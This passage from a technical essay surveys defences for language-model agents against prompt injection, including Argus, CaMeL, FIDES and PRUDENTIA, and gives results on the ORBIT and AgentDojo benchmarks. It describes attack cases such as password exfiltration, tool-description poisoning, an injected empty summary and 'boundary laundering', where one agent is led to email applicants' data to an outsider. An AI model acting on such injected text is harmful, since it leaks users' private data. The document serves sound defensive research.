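Argus also tracks sensitive data. A process that opens a file of stored passwords gets a label, which spreads to any file the process writes and any program it starts. A labelled process may send data to a destination that the user named, but the language model must decide whether it may send data to a host that is only on the approved list. The labels link steps that look harmless individually, such as reading a password, compressing it and uploading the result.

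To test Argus, Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT, a benchmark with 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, in which agents run real commands. Across four models, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 45.5 percent without Argus to 74.1 percent with it, while task completion fell by 0.7 points. Results varied widely by model. With Argus, all attacks failed against Claude Opus 4.7, but that model had already resisted 91.9 percent without it. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised an alarm in 27.9 percent of the harmless runs.

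The researchers also tested CaMeL on ORBIT with GPT-5.1, the model that was easiest to mislead:

| Defence | Attacks that failed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 98.4% |
| CaMeL | 54.8% | 77.0% |
| Argus | 61.1% | 98.2% |

CaMeL's result is poor compared with its near-perfect record on AgentDojo. In 15 of the 126 scenarios, the hostile text was in the user's own task, which CaMeL trusts by design, but that explains only some of the failures. The agent in ORBIT acts by running shell commands, and separating the planner from the data may help less when one tool can do almost anything. The people who built ORBIT also built Argus, so an independent test would be more convincing.

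Argus did worst where an attack resembled normal work. With GPT-5.1, it stopped only 20 percent of the attacks that misused web searches. It would probably also miss the GitHub leak. The private text would arrive over the network instead of from a file that Argus treats as sensitive, and a user who asks for help with a GitHub project has given the agent a reason to send data to GitHub.

### Tasks that come from the data

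A user may want an agent to follow instructions that it finds in a document. If the user asks it to "complete the tasks on today's to-do list," CaMeL's planner can't write the steps without reading the list. The program it writes can choose between steps that it already contains, but it can't add new ones. Costa and colleagues classified 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10 percent of its travel tasks, and over 40 percent of its banking and Slack tasks as depending on data in this way.

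Their solution is to let the planner open the list and accept the restrictions that follow. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, also lets the agent ask the user to endorse a variable's contents as trusted before opening it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

This serves the same purpose as the endorsed commands in Rajani and colleagues' language, except that the user decides while the agent is running. It is convenient, but it makes a mistake more harmful. A user who overlooks one hostile sentence in a long email gives the agent permission to act on it. Approving each call separately would have given the user another chance to notice the sentence.

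### Who decides on the labels

All of these systems depend on someone labelling data or tools correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field in AgentDojo as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. That works for a controlled experiment, but people running a real mailbox don't know in advance where attackers will write. A cautious company would have to mark more fields as untrusted, and its agent would probably complete fewer tasks than the table shows.

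It is sometimes easier to determine who may read a piece of data. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, though they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. A document might instead start with a default label, which the system could raise to trusted after a classifier finds no hostile instructions. But the classifier can miss such instructions, and the policy would then treat a hostile document as trusted.

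*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests ways to keep labels from being too restrictive. Signed documentation, or a code change from a maintainer whose identity the system has verified, might deserve more trust than an anonymous comment. Graded labels could be based on an estimate of how much of a source's information an output contains, instead of giving the output the source's full restrictions. In the bug fix example, a graded label might let the agent publish the one corrected line. But somebody would have to decide how much private information is too much, and even a small amount could include a password.

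CaMeL's policies also take work, and because they apply to one call at a time, they are awkward for a rule such as "every ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated". Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the planner's whole program before the interpreter runs any of it. In one example, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects an important computer from the network. If the program has a path without that approval, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner, which can then repair the program.

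A language model can help translate such rules from plain English into formal logic. That saves effort, but the formal check would not catch a mistranslated rule. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops in a way that can make it reject some safe programs.

### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to systems like FIDES because it sets an agent that must work without human help against an undefended agent that nobody stops. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before many actions. A fairer comparison would count how often each agent has to ask the user.

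They ran AgentDojo again with OpenAI's o3-mini and assumed that a person would approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. With labels added, the agent asked only when a call broke a policy and needed 32.4. FIDES needed 18.8 and completed a similar share of tasks.

PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and policies so it can look for a route that needs no approval. It also requires the planner to justify opening a variable before it does so. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but its task completion was slightly lower, at 73.2 percent compared with 75.7 percent.

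The table shows how many tasks each agent completed with o3-mini when nobody was available to approve anything.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before consequential actions | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

This is a good answer to the objection that strict policies produce too many approval prompts. But a company may still want someone to approve large payments, because the labels can't show that a model has misunderstood the user or made up an invoice number.

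### False content in a permitted place

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner protects the choice of actions but doesn't ensure that the data they use is true. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through the screen, makes this distinction. Hostile content can still affect what the quarantined model returns, and that answer may become an argument or determine which branch of the program runs.

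In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent sends the empty summary to the right person, and no call breaks the policy. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring trusted arguments where this matters. For a bank transfer, a policy could require the account number to come from the user or a verified list, much as ScopeGate does. A summary of a stranger's email can't meet that condition, because its content has to come from the stranger.

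The planner also trusts the tool descriptions. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA do not aim to stop tool poisoning. In the first WhatsApp test, CaMeL's planner would have read the trivia server's description and might have written the attacker's number into its program. A policy that checks who may read the data could still have prevented the leak, since the attacker was not permitted to read the chat history. With policies off, CaMeL would not have stopped the message.

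### Gaps in the tracking

A label is useful only if it follows the data everywhere. Garby and colleagues found that secrets can escape CaMeL's tracking in some corner cases, including through ordinary software around the interpreter. They also note that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. Its designers named such a proof as important further work.

Some of these gaps involve the implicit influence that Rajani and colleagues described, where data affects which steps a program takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked definitions to show that tags which follow only the data are insufficient for some plans. CaMeL's strict mode also tags the results of steps chosen this way. FIDES deliberately leaves this channel open, because closing it would block most public actions once the agent had read anything private.

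Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that data can't influence a result unless its label permits it, though the proof doesn't rule out data affecting whether the program finishes. A program can make an exception only through an explicit endorsement, which a reviewer can find in the code. On the banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies. The proof covers only the labels, so somebody still has to write policies that use them well.

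Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include CaMeL's co-designer Shumailov, built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL. A coordinator gets data about job applicants from a database agent and has a third agent send a summary to a colleague. Hostile text in the database could not change the first two agents' programs. But the coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, and that agent's planner treated the instructions as a trusted request. The third agent then also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

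They call this boundary laundering, and it accounted for every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their version of AgentDojo. Their fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's result from entering the instructions, and the tags stay on the data when it passes to the next agent. After this change, no attack succeeded in the same tests, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches an agent takes.
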